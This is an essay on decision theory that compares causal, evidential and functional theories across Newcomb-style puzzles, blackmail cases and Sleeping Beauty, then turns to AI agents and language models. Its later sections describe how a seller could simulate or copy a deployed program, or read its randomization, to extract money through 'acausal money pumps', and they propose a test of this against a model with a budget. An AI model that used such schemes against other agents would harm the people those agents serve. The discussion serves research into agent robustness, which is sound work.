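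### Newcomb Coin Toss

Wells builds a second case in which evidential agents do end up poorer. The case starts from the game Watson and Dudley played, where a fair coin determines whether a box contains a $6,000 check or a $4,000 invoice. The agent can take the box for free or buy it for $3,000. Nobody has a good reason to pay, because the contents are the same either way.

Wells then adds a predictor and a light. After the coin toss, the predictor forecasts whether the agent will buy the box, and sets the light by these rules:

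- If the box holds the check and she expects the agent to take it for free, she turns the light on.
- If the box holds the invoice and she expects the agent to buy it, she turns the light off.
- Otherwise, she tosses another coin to decide.

The agent may look at the light for free before choosing. To choose without looking, it must pay $2,000.

Suppose the predictor is perfect and the agent sees that the light is on. If it buys the box, she expected that, and with that prediction the light can be on only if the box holds the check. Buying would therefore mean a certain gain of $3,000. If it takes the box for free, the chance of a check is only two thirds, for an average of $2,667. An evidential agent buys. When the light is off, the same kind of reasoning again favors buying:

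| | Buy for $3,000 | Take for free |
|---|---|---|
| Light on | $3,000 | $2,667 |
| Light off | −$3,667 | −$4,000 |

So an evidential agent that looks will throw away $3,000 whatever it sees. It knows this in advance, and before it has seen the light, it regards buying as a waste of money, because its choice is then no evidence about the coin. Its average results are:

- Look, then buy: 0.5 × $3,000 − 0.5 × $7,000 = −$2,000
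- Pay the fee, then take the box for free: 0.5 × $4,000 − 0.5 × $6,000 = −$1,000
- Look, then take the box for free: 0.5 × $6,000 − 0.5 × $4,000 = $1,000

The evidential agent can't trust itself to follow the last of these plans, so it pays the fee. A causal agent looks at the light, takes the box for free and finishes $2,000 ahead of the evidential agent on average. Even if the predictor is only 99% reliable, buying looks about $200 better to the evidential agent than taking the box for free, whether the light is on or off.

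For both agents, a fair coin determines whether the box is filled, so unequal opportunity cannot explain the gap between them. Causal theorists use that explanation for their own losses in Newcomb's problem. Wells concludes that evidential decision theory is wrong.

### Whether the agent could bind itself

An evidential agent that could commit itself at the start would look at the light and take the box for free. Some philosophers conclude from this that only its inability to commit is at fault. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne hold that strange results should not count against a theory if they arise only for agents who cannot commit themselves.

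Wells replies that causal agents in this game cannot bind themselves either and still do better, so the inability to bind does not explain why evidential agents end up poorer. Wells accepts only a weaker principle, which excuses a theory for a bad result if no theory could avoid that result without binding. CDT avoids this result without binding, so the principle does not excuse EDT.

The weaker principle also counts against CDT. The causal buyer who pays 20 cents on Monday to cancel Tuesday's sale would do better if he could bind himself, and an evidential buyer keeps the 20 cents without binding himself. So for each theory there is a game in which its followers pay to avoid their own later choices and followers of the other theory pay nothing.

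The buyer learns nothing about the boxes overnight, between its two decisions, whereas the agent in Newcomb Coin Toss would see the light before its second decision. Someone can therefore condemn the buyer and excuse the evidential agent if they object to paying for protection from a later choice only when the agent learns nothing new before making it. But the evidential agent still has to explain why seeing the light should make it want to pay $3,000 for something it can have for free.

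### Ahmed's reply and Weatherson's game

Ahmed replied to Wells in 2020. According to Weatherson, Ahmed considers the comparison unfair because the two agents start in different situations, with different evidence about what they will do. The evidential agent knows that it will follow EDT after seeing the light, and the causal agent knows that it will follow CDT. A causal agent that expected to convert to EDT before the second decision would also pay the $2,000.

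This reply would also excuse the fee the causal buyer pays on Monday, since an evidential agent that expected to follow CDT on Tuesday would pay it too. Weatherson adds that one-boxers and two-boxers in Newcomb's problem also have different beliefs about the opaque box. If such differences make a comparison unfair, the one-boxer's wealth is not evidence for EDT.

Weatherson's signaling game, in which a demon that has foreseen the agent's strategy guesses how a coin landed, is meant to avoid Ahmed's complaint altogether. The agent's payoffs, in units of utility, are:

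| | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, signal Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, signal Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, signal Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, signal Down | 0 | 44 |

After heads, every theory recommends Up, because even the worse result is 40. After tails, the agent's prospects depend on what the demon expected.

If the demon expected Up after both heads and tails, it learns nothing from Up and guesses at random, so the agent averages 34. It would also guess at random after an unexpected Down, and the agent would average 22. If the demon expected Down after tails, it takes Up as a sign of heads and guesses wrongly, and the agent gets 40. It takes Down as a sign of tails and guesses correctly, and the agent gets 44.

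With these prospects, an evidential agent signals Down, while Gallow's greatest-improvement rule favors Up. The average results are:

| | After heads | After tails | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | 40 | 44 | 42 |
| Gallow's theory | 220 | 34 | 127 |

When the coin lands tails, both agents know that they would have signaled Up after heads and that the demon foresaw this. Weatherson therefore denies that the agents choose differently because they have different beliefs about their own behavior.

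The theories disagree only after tails, where the evidential agent earns 10 more, so its lower overall average is weak evidence against EDT. Weatherson argues that evidential theorists cannot consistently use average riches to decide between theories, but he leaves open whether supporters of theories like FDT can. He does not claim to have refuted EDT. A functional agent that chose a whole policy would signal Up after both results and average 127.

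*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) proves that CDT does at least as well as EDT on average if agents have correct models of their situation and the theory they follow affects their utility only through the act it recommends. A predictor who rewards agents for the theory they follow violates the second condition. Without such assumptions, the paper finds no general ranking.

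### Sleeping Beauty

Evidential agents can also face a Dutch book in the Sleeping Beauty problem. Experimenters put a woman to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once. If it lands tails, they wake her twice and erase her memory of the first awakening. "Halfers" say that when she wakes, her credence in heads should be one half, and "thirders" say one third.

Some philosophers had argued that halfers in the Sleeping Beauty problem could escape Dutch books by following EDT. Vincent Conitzer responded in *A Dutch book against Sleeping Beauties who are evidential decision theorists*, which *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) cites. He devised a set of bets for a variant of the problem and argued that they guarantee an evidential agent a loss whether it is a halfer or a thirder. The argument assumes that Beauty treats her present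 choice as evidence of what she does at other awakenings, including ones where her information is different but symmetrical. An evidential theorist could reject the conclusion by denying that Beauty's choice is evidence of what she does at those other awakenings.

### Refusing a blackmailer

FDT avoids the fee in Newcomb Coin Toss and the payment in Evidential Blackmail, but its critics object to how it handles more ordinary threats. Soares and Fallenstein describe one they call Counterfactual Blackmail. A researcher has written a computer virus that would cost both her and a trading agent at least $150 million. Once she releases it, it will stop only if the agent pays $100 million within a day. She releases it only if she is sure the agent will pay.

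Once the researcher has released the virus, causal and evidential agents both pay, because losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. She therefore threatens both. A functional agent that chooses by policy refuses, and if the researcher can predict this perfectly, she leaves it alone.

Schwarz objects to this refusal with the case of a man who has done something that would ruin him if it became public, and who can keep it secret by paying a blackmailer $1 once. The blackmailer is extremely reliable but not infallible, so someone who follows FDT may still face the demand. The victim is certain that nothing similar will ever happen to him again. Schwarz says that FDT forbids him to pay, and calls this insane because the victim can no longer choose to avoid the blackmail.

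A refuser's expected loss depends on the blackmailer's accuracy. Let r be the chance that she correctly predicts whether a victim will pay, and suppose she threatens only those she expects to pay. Then a payer loses the sum demanded with probability r, and a refuser suffers the full harm with probability 1 − r.

- In Counterfactual Blackmail, with the harm set at $150 million, refusing costs less on average if r is above 60%.
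- In Schwarz's case, if ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, refusing costs less only if the blackmailer errs less than about once in a million times.

If she were right 99% of the time, refusing would on average cost $10,000 and save less than a dollar, and FDT would recommend paying. A functional agent that does refuse therefore loses less on average than a causal one, and does worse only in the rare cases when someone blackmails it by mistake.

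Schwarz grants that both ways of measuring success make sense. An engineer who wanted to build an agent that does well over its lifetime would care about how often people threaten it. But the engineer could also build a causal agent so proud that it would rather face ruin than pay. Blackmailers would foresee its refusal too. Schwarz therefore doubts that the benefits of resisting threats support FDT, since changing what an agent wants can bring the same benefits.

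He adds that an engineer would avoid FDT if someone planned to punish its followers. Yudkowsky and Soares call it unfair to reward or punish agents for the procedure by which they decide, as a tyrant who fines functional agents would. They see nothing unfair in responding to a prediction of what an agent will do, because any agent can perform the rewarded act. By this standard, a blackmailer who avoids agents he expects to refuse is a fair test.

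### Counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov posted a case online in 2009 in which a functional agent pays even though nobody has threatened it. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, she gives the agent $10,000, provided she predicts that the agent would have paid her $100 after tails. If it lands tails, she asks for the $100. The coin has landed tails, and the agent knows it will get nothing for paying.

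Causal and evidential agents keep their money. A functional agent that judges policies by the probabilities before the toss pays. With a perfect predictor, its policy is worth:

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950

A policy of paying gains money on average over both results of the coin, while a policy of refusing gains nothing. But the agent that pays loses $100 in the situation where it has to decide. Defenders say that before the toss, the agent would have wanted to commit to paying. Critics answer that the agent knows the coin landed tails, so the $10,000 is irrelevant.

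The name "counterfactual mugging" is misleading, since an honest mugger cannot make money this way. She loses an average of $4,950 to each agent that is willing to pay, and if she cut the prize below $100, a functional agent would refuse. A dishonest mugger could claim tails every time, but the agent would then lose money because it was deceived about the game, which would prove nothing about its rationality.

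It is also unclear which versions of FDT recommend paying. The online post *Operationalizing FDT* discusses a related case, Parfit's hitchhiker, in which a driver rescues a man from the desert only if she predicts that he will pay her once they reach town. A functional agent pays. The post explains that to get this result, the calculation must "forget" that the man is already in town, because whether he is there depends on what his algorithm does.

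An agent that forgets only observations of that kind would still refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging. The coin does not depend on the agent's algorithm, so the agent would remember that it landed tails. To pay, the agent has to ignore everything it has learned from the toss onward, or choose a policy as if it had not yet learned it.

### Bomb

The philosopher William MacAskill published a harsher case in 2019. The agent must take one of two open boxes. The right-hand box is empty and costs $100. The left-hand box is free, but taking it sets off a bomb that will burn the agent to death. A predictor who died long ago placed the bomb there because she predicted that the agent would take the right-hand box. If she had predicted the left-hand box, she would not have placed a bomb in it. She made her prediction by simulating the agent, and she errs only once in a trillion trillion predictions.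 The agent knows all this from a note she left. The agent is also the last person in the universe, so its choice cannot affect its reputation.

CDT and EDT both recommend paying the $100, since the agent can see the bomb. FDT recommends the left-hand box, because if the agent's procedure returned "left" in this situation, the simulation would almost certainly have returned it too, and the predictor would not have put the bomb there. Returning "left" instead of "right" saves the agent $100 nearly every time, but kills it once in a trillion trillion times. FDT would recommend paying only if the agent valued its life at more than about a hundred trillion trillion dollars.

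A functional agent therefore saves almost $100 on average, but burns to death in the situation that MacAskill describes. Defenders reply that this situation hardly ever arises for agents who would take the left-hand box. They argue that judging FDT by it means accepting a loss in nearly every possible case to avoid a loss in a case that will almost certainly never occur.

The disagreement is between two principles. Critics hold that it is irrational to knowingly make things worse, while defenders hold that following a correct theory should not require abandoning it, as following CDT does when someone is about to predict the agent's choices. An agent facing the bomb cannot satisfy the critics' principle and also act on the policy it would have adopted in advance.

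MacAskill suggests that the two sides may be answering different questions, one about which acts are rational and the other about which decision procedure is best to have. If FDT answers only the question about procedures, it does not conflict with CDT, and a causal theorist could recommend building functional agents while insisting that they sometimes act irrationally. But Yudkowsky and Soares present FDT as a theory of what it is rational to do.

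### Procreation

In Schwarz's Procreation, FDT tells a man to have children who will make him miserable, because his father probably faced the same choice and followed the same theory. Schwarz observes that functional agents in this case have much worse lives than causal agents.

The son ends up in this position without an unlikely error, unlike the agent facing the bomb. Every functional agent who exists and faces the choice pays the price. The son comes out ahead on average only if the comparison includes sons who are never born. A defender can make that comparison and say that the son is like the hitchhiker, who is rescued because he is someone who pays.

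The son's disposition had no effect on his father, though, whereas the hitchhiker's own disposition persuaded the driver. An engineer designing only the son would make him a causal agent, since he would still exist and could remain childless. Schwarz uses this difference to show that FDT counts the benefits of the theory's having recommended the same act to someone else, as well as the benefits of an agent's own character. Defenders could avoid the result by denying that father and son compute the same function, but that reply would also weaken their case for declining when a seller predicts by statistics. Such a seller can take money from functional agents on average.

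### Dynamic inconsistency beyond causal decision theory

Ahmed has argued that CDT's dynamic inconsistency is a reason to prefer EDT. In a 2018 conference talk, *Evidence, Causality, and Sequential Choice*, Rothfus used an example from Brian Skyrms to argue that evidential agents do little better. In a 2020 paper, Rothfus proves that EDT is consistent within a restricted class of problems but has a mixed record overall, failing, for example, in Viewcomb and Newcomb Coin Toss.

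A forthcoming paper by Rothfus and a co-author, *Deference and Decision*, concerns two principles that these cases bring into conflict:

- Never assess what to do by the value of events that your evidence rules out.
- If you know what a better-informed version of yourself would do, do the same now.

According to the abstract, no theory that agrees with EDT and CDT whenever those two agree can satisfy both principles. In Viewcomb, an evidential agent pays money to take only one box, even though it knows that it would take both whatever it saw. This violates the principle about better-informed selves. CDT must also violate at least one of the principles. The proof does not cover FDT, because FDT pays in counterfactual mugging, where EDT and CDT both refuse. But FDT pays because it gives weight to a prize for heads when it knows that the coin landed tails, which the principle about evidence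 forbids.

*Evidence, causality, and sequential choice* (Rothfus, *Theory and Decision*, 2024) shows that, under the assumptions about belief used to charge CDT and EDT with dynamic inconsistency, every theory that satisfies two attractive postulates is also dynamically inconsistent. A theory whose followers always carry out the plans they would have made in advance, as followers of policy-based FDT are supposed to, must therefore violate at least one of the postulates.

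A causal theorist can use this result to deny that inconsistency is a special fault of CDT. The result does not show that every inconsistent agent can be made to lose money through its inconsistency, or that followers of different theories would lose equally often. It also does not help the buyer in the original Adversarial Offer, who makes only one choice and has no earlier plan to abandon.

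## Agents whose code can be read or simulated

A causal theorist has less reason to doubt that a seller could predict the buyer well enough to profit from the Adversarial Offer when the buyer is a computer program rather than a careful person. A deterministic program always returns the same output for the same input, so a seller who has a copy and knows what input the program will receive can run the copy beforehand to see which box the program will buy.

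### Running the buyer in advance

Neal contrasts simulating a program with simulating a person. Quantum physics rules out a perfect copy of a brain, and a slightly inaccurate copy might lack a stray memory that would change the person's decision. Anyone with access to a digital computer, however, can copy its state exactly. If a program deliberates in an artificial environment, a predictor can run a duplicate in the same environment on a faster computer and learn its choice before the original starts.

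Programmers have built simple predictors of this kind to test reinforcement learning agents, which learn from rewards by trial and error. *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes test environments that keep their own copy of the agent. One of them gives the copy the same training as the agent, then runs it to determine what the agent would do if every reward so far had been zero.

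A perfect prediction makes the buyer's loss certain and lets the seller promise any prize, because she never has to pay it. Suppose she offers two boxes at $499 each and promises to put $1,000 in each box she predicts the program will not buy. A causal program must think at least one box is at least 50% likely to be full, so it expects to gain at least $500 − $499 = $1 by buying that box. It buys a box, which is empty, and loses $499.

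If the program draws a random number from a physical source after the seller has copied its code, she can't foresee the draw, but she can still read the probabilities from the code. If the program takes box 1 with 70% probability, she fills only box 2 and, at the original prices, gains 10 cents per sale on average. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, but according to a comment on *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*, an informal test of chatbots, the distribution of their answers is still predictable.

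Inputs that the seller cannot see have a similar effect. Neal's perfect prediction requires that the program receive no input from outside its artificial environment, such as live video. A deployed program might also have private instructions or memories of earlier conversations, but these protect it only to the extent that its choice of box depends on them. If the seller runs the program with a hundred plausible sets of instructions and it buys box 1 under 90 of them, she can predict its choice well without knowing its actual instructions.

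She also has to pay for the computation and finish it before the buyer acts. Running a program that takes a week on a large computer would cost far more than the 25 cents she expects from an ordinary sale, so she would need higher stakes or a shortcut. For example, if the code settles ties in favor of box 1, she may not need to run it. The buyer can't easily work out her prediction by running her program first, because her program would run the buyer, which would run her program again, and so on.

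### Two copies and no predictor

A bookmaker who deals with two copies of the same causal program doesn't need to predict anything. She offers each copy two boxes for $1 apiece and promises to pay it $3 for any box it buys, unless the other copy buys the same one. Neither copy can see or influence what the other does, and each cares only about its own money.

Each copy faces the payoffs of the Adversarial Offer, with the other copy's choice in place of the prediction. Whatever a copy believes about the other's choice, buying one box or the other has a causal value of 50 cents or more, so both copies buy. Because they run the same code on the same input, they buy the same box, and each loses $1 that it could have kept by declining, whatever the other did. The bookmaker knows nothing that the copies don't, so she satisfies Gustafsson's rule for a fair money pump. An evidential program declines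 because it expects its copy to choose as it does.

The scheme works only if the copies cannot coordinate. If the bookmaker called them A and B, they could follow a convention that A takes box 1 and B takes box 2. Each would gain $2, and neither would have a causal reason to deviate. Tossing private coins would also help, because the copies would choose different boxes half the time and gain 50 cents each on average.

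The proof that a copy should buy also fails if the two copies share a bank account and care only about its balance. Suppose each thinks the other is equally likely to buy either box. If a copy buys, the account gains $4 when they choose different boxes and loses $2 when they choose the same one, for an average gain of $1. If it declines, the other copy's box always pays, and the account gains $2. So declining is better, but a copy that expected the other to decline would want to buy.

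### When the buyer might be the simulation

If a predictor runs a detailed simulation of someone, that person may not be able to tell whether they are the original or the simulation. Neal, among others, argues that this gives a causal agent a reason to take one box in Newcomb's problem. For the original, taking one box sacrifices $1,000. For the simulation, it causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the opaque box. An agent that thinks it is equally likely to be either, and wants the original to do well, values one-boxing above two-boxing by:

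0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500

Neal thinks that only simulation could predict people almost perfectly. If so, CDT also recommends one-boxing in the cases where one-boxing is most appealing, so those cases don't support EDT over CDT.

The same uncertainty does less for a buyer in the Adversarial Offer. Consider again the seller who runs the buyer's program half the time and otherwise tosses a coin to guess which box it will buy. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* models a 75% accurate predictor in Newcomb's problem in a similar way. The program might be in one of three situations:

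- It is the real buyer, and the seller tossed a coin. Either box is worth 50 cents.
- It is the real buyer, and the seller ran a simulation. A box holds $3 unless the simulation chose it.
- It is the simulation. Its choice determines which boxes the seller fills for the real buyer.

As in the Sleeping Beauty problem, philosophers disagree about how likely each situation is. A thirder gives each a probability of one third. If the program wants the real buyer to make as much money as possible, its causal values then depend on what it expects its other instance to do:

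| Expected choice of the other instance | Buy box 1 | Buy box 2 | Buy neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% box 1, 50% box 2 | $0.50 | $0.50 | $0.67 |
| 80% box 1, 20% box 2 | −$0.10 | $1.10 | $0.67 |
| Neither | $0.83 | $0.83 | $0 |

In the first row, CDT recommends declining, because a simulation that declines causes the seller to fill both boxes, and the real buyer then collects $3 from whichever one it buys. The proof that a causal buyer must always buy therefore no longer holds. In the last row, the program expects its other instance to decline too, and this reason for declining disappears. None of the three choices is ratifiable, as in the original offer. A deterministic program with the beliefs in the second row buys box 2, as does its simulation, and it loses 25 cents on average. If the program reasons as halfers do and gives only a 25% chance to being the simulation, declining is never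 better than buying the better box.

### What the simulation has to care about

A simulated buyer that cared only about its own money would have nothing to gain or lose, so the program would choose as if it were certainly the real buyer, and buy a box. Neal finds it bizarre for a simulated person to be indifferent to the original's money, since the simulation has nearly the same thoughts as the original and never knows that it isn't the original. People also change from minute to minute, so someone who cared only about their exact present self would have no reason to care about their own future.

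Whether a program and a simulation of it have the same aim depends on how its designers specified its goal. They do if the goal is to raise the balance of a particular bank account, but not if each running copy is meant to maximize its own reward. Neal also doubts that the right decision for an AI in Newcomb's problem must be the right one for a human, partly because it is unclear whether two identical runs of a program would be two conscious beings or one.

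The program must also be unable to tell which instance it is. If it receives a live signal that the seller could not have reproduced, it knows it is the real buyer and has its original causal reason to buy. The seller may still predict it correctly if the signal doesn't affect which box it picks. She could also work out the choice from the code without simulating the buyer. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* suggests that an agent might even then treat the prediction as a copy of itself, because the prediction matches what it does. A causal theorist who accepts this has to allow that an agent might be something that doesn't think.

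### Private randomness and the simulation reply

The simulation reply works better if the buyer can randomize and the simulation randomizes independently. With the seller described above, the best plan is to decline one time in six and otherwise choose evenly between the boxes. This earns about 52 cents on average, compared with 50 cents for always buying a random box. Declining some of the time helps because the seller fills both boxes when the simulation declines. A thirder following this plan gives all three options the same causal value, about 56 cents, so CDT permits the plan.

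*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* proves a general result of this kind. If the prediction varies smoothly with the agent's probabilities of choosing each act, some beliefs about which instance the agent is make the best advance plan acceptable to CDT. The same beliefs can also make worse plans acceptable. In one example, a woman and her twin face a version of the prisoner's dilemma. CDT permits her to cooperate about 88% of the time, which is best for her, but also about 36% of the time, which is the worst she could do.

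The result doesn't cover a seller who leaves both boxes empty whenever she finds any randomizing in the code, because her response jumps as soon as the probability of a choice falls below 100%. The paper shows that in some problems with such jumps, no reasonable set of beliefs about being a simulation leads CDT to the best plan. The result also assumes that the agent's instances make independent random draws. The simulation reply therefore helps a deterministic program least, and that is the easiest buyer to run in advance.

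### Learning systems

In 2021, Bell, Linsefors, Oesterheld and Skalse studied reinforcement learning in environments resembling Newcomb's problem. According to *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning*, these environments can respond to what the agent would have done if its latest observation had been different. Taking one box is the optimal strategy in this form of Newcomb's problem, but not every learning method will necessarily find it.

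*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) argues that causal and evidential agents both misrepresent the problem's causal structure. Infra-Bayesian agents use a set of probability distributions and plan for the worst one in it, much like the buyer with imprecise credences.

### What language models know and prefer

In December 2024, Oesterheld and several co-authors published DTBench, a set of questions for language models, and found that more capable models were more likely to take one box in Newcomb's problem. DTBench is now part of a larger index of philosophical reasoning. Epoch AI counts 407 questions with objectively correct answers, such as those about what a given theory recommends, and 130 about what the model itself favors. Random guessing would get 40% of the first group right. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026)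 report in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* that Claude Fable 5 gets 98%.

A high score shows that a model can work out what CDT recommends, but not that the model follows it. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* asked seven chatbots from early 2026 what they would do in Newcomb's problem, and all seven took one box. When the million dollars became $1,001, DeepSeek and Kimi switched to two boxes. With a 99% reliable predictor, EDT also recommends the switch, because one box is then worth about $991 and both about $1,010. The models that kept to one box may have assumed a perfect predictor or repeated a familiar answer. The test used only a few prompts, and its author warns that the wording may have influenced the replies.

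### Training a model toward causal reasoning

*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* describes a more controlled experiment that shows how training can change such preferences. Researchers trained the language model Kimi K2.6 on prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself. Each copy gets 1 point if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 2 points and the other loses 1.

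For each of 32 prompts, the model produced 16 answers at every training step. The researchers scored each answer by its average points against the other 15, then reinforced answers above the group's average and discouraged those below it. Suppose 12 answers cooperate and 4 defect. A cooperator averages 0.47 points, a defector averages 1.6 and the group averages 0.75, so training reinforces defection. But if all 16 defect, each scores zero, whereas each would score 1 if all cooperated. Like CDT, the scoring holds the other answers fixed while evaluating each one.

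Training converged after 70 steps, and the change extended to abstract questions:

- Over 1,000 samples, the trained model was 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as the correct decision theory.
- On DTBench's 130 questions about preferences, 24 answers moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and 2 moved the other way.
- Asked whether cooperating with a twin is irrational, the model said yes in 18 of 20 samples, compared with none before training.

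The researchers designed the experiment to produce the effect with few resources. They think companies are very unlikely to train models on games exactly like this one, but they expect that other multi-agent training could have a weaker effect in the same direction. They also think further training might easily reverse the effect. The result also depends on how the training scores answers, since the learner that Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer designed learns to decline a simplified Adversarial Offer.

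### Whether any deployed system has lost money

None of these experiments shows a deployed system losing money to a scheme like the Adversarial Offer, and there seems to be no public demonstration of such a loss. A fundraising page quoted in *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* predicts that future AI systems that follow CDT would be open to "acausal money pumps", meaning schemes that exploit correlations the agent can't causally influence.

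Current models may not be easy to exploit with such offers. When the researchers who trained Kimi asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol which decision theory they preferred, each chose FDT in all 100 samples. A model that acted on that answer would decline the offer from a seller who ran a copy of it. But answers to questions about decision theory are weak evidence of how a model would spend money during a long task.

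A direct test would give a model a budget and let a seller try her offer on a copy with the same instructions before making it to the model. If the model's weights are downloadable, the seller could run the copy on her own computer. For other models, she could buy access, though she might not know the model's private instructions.
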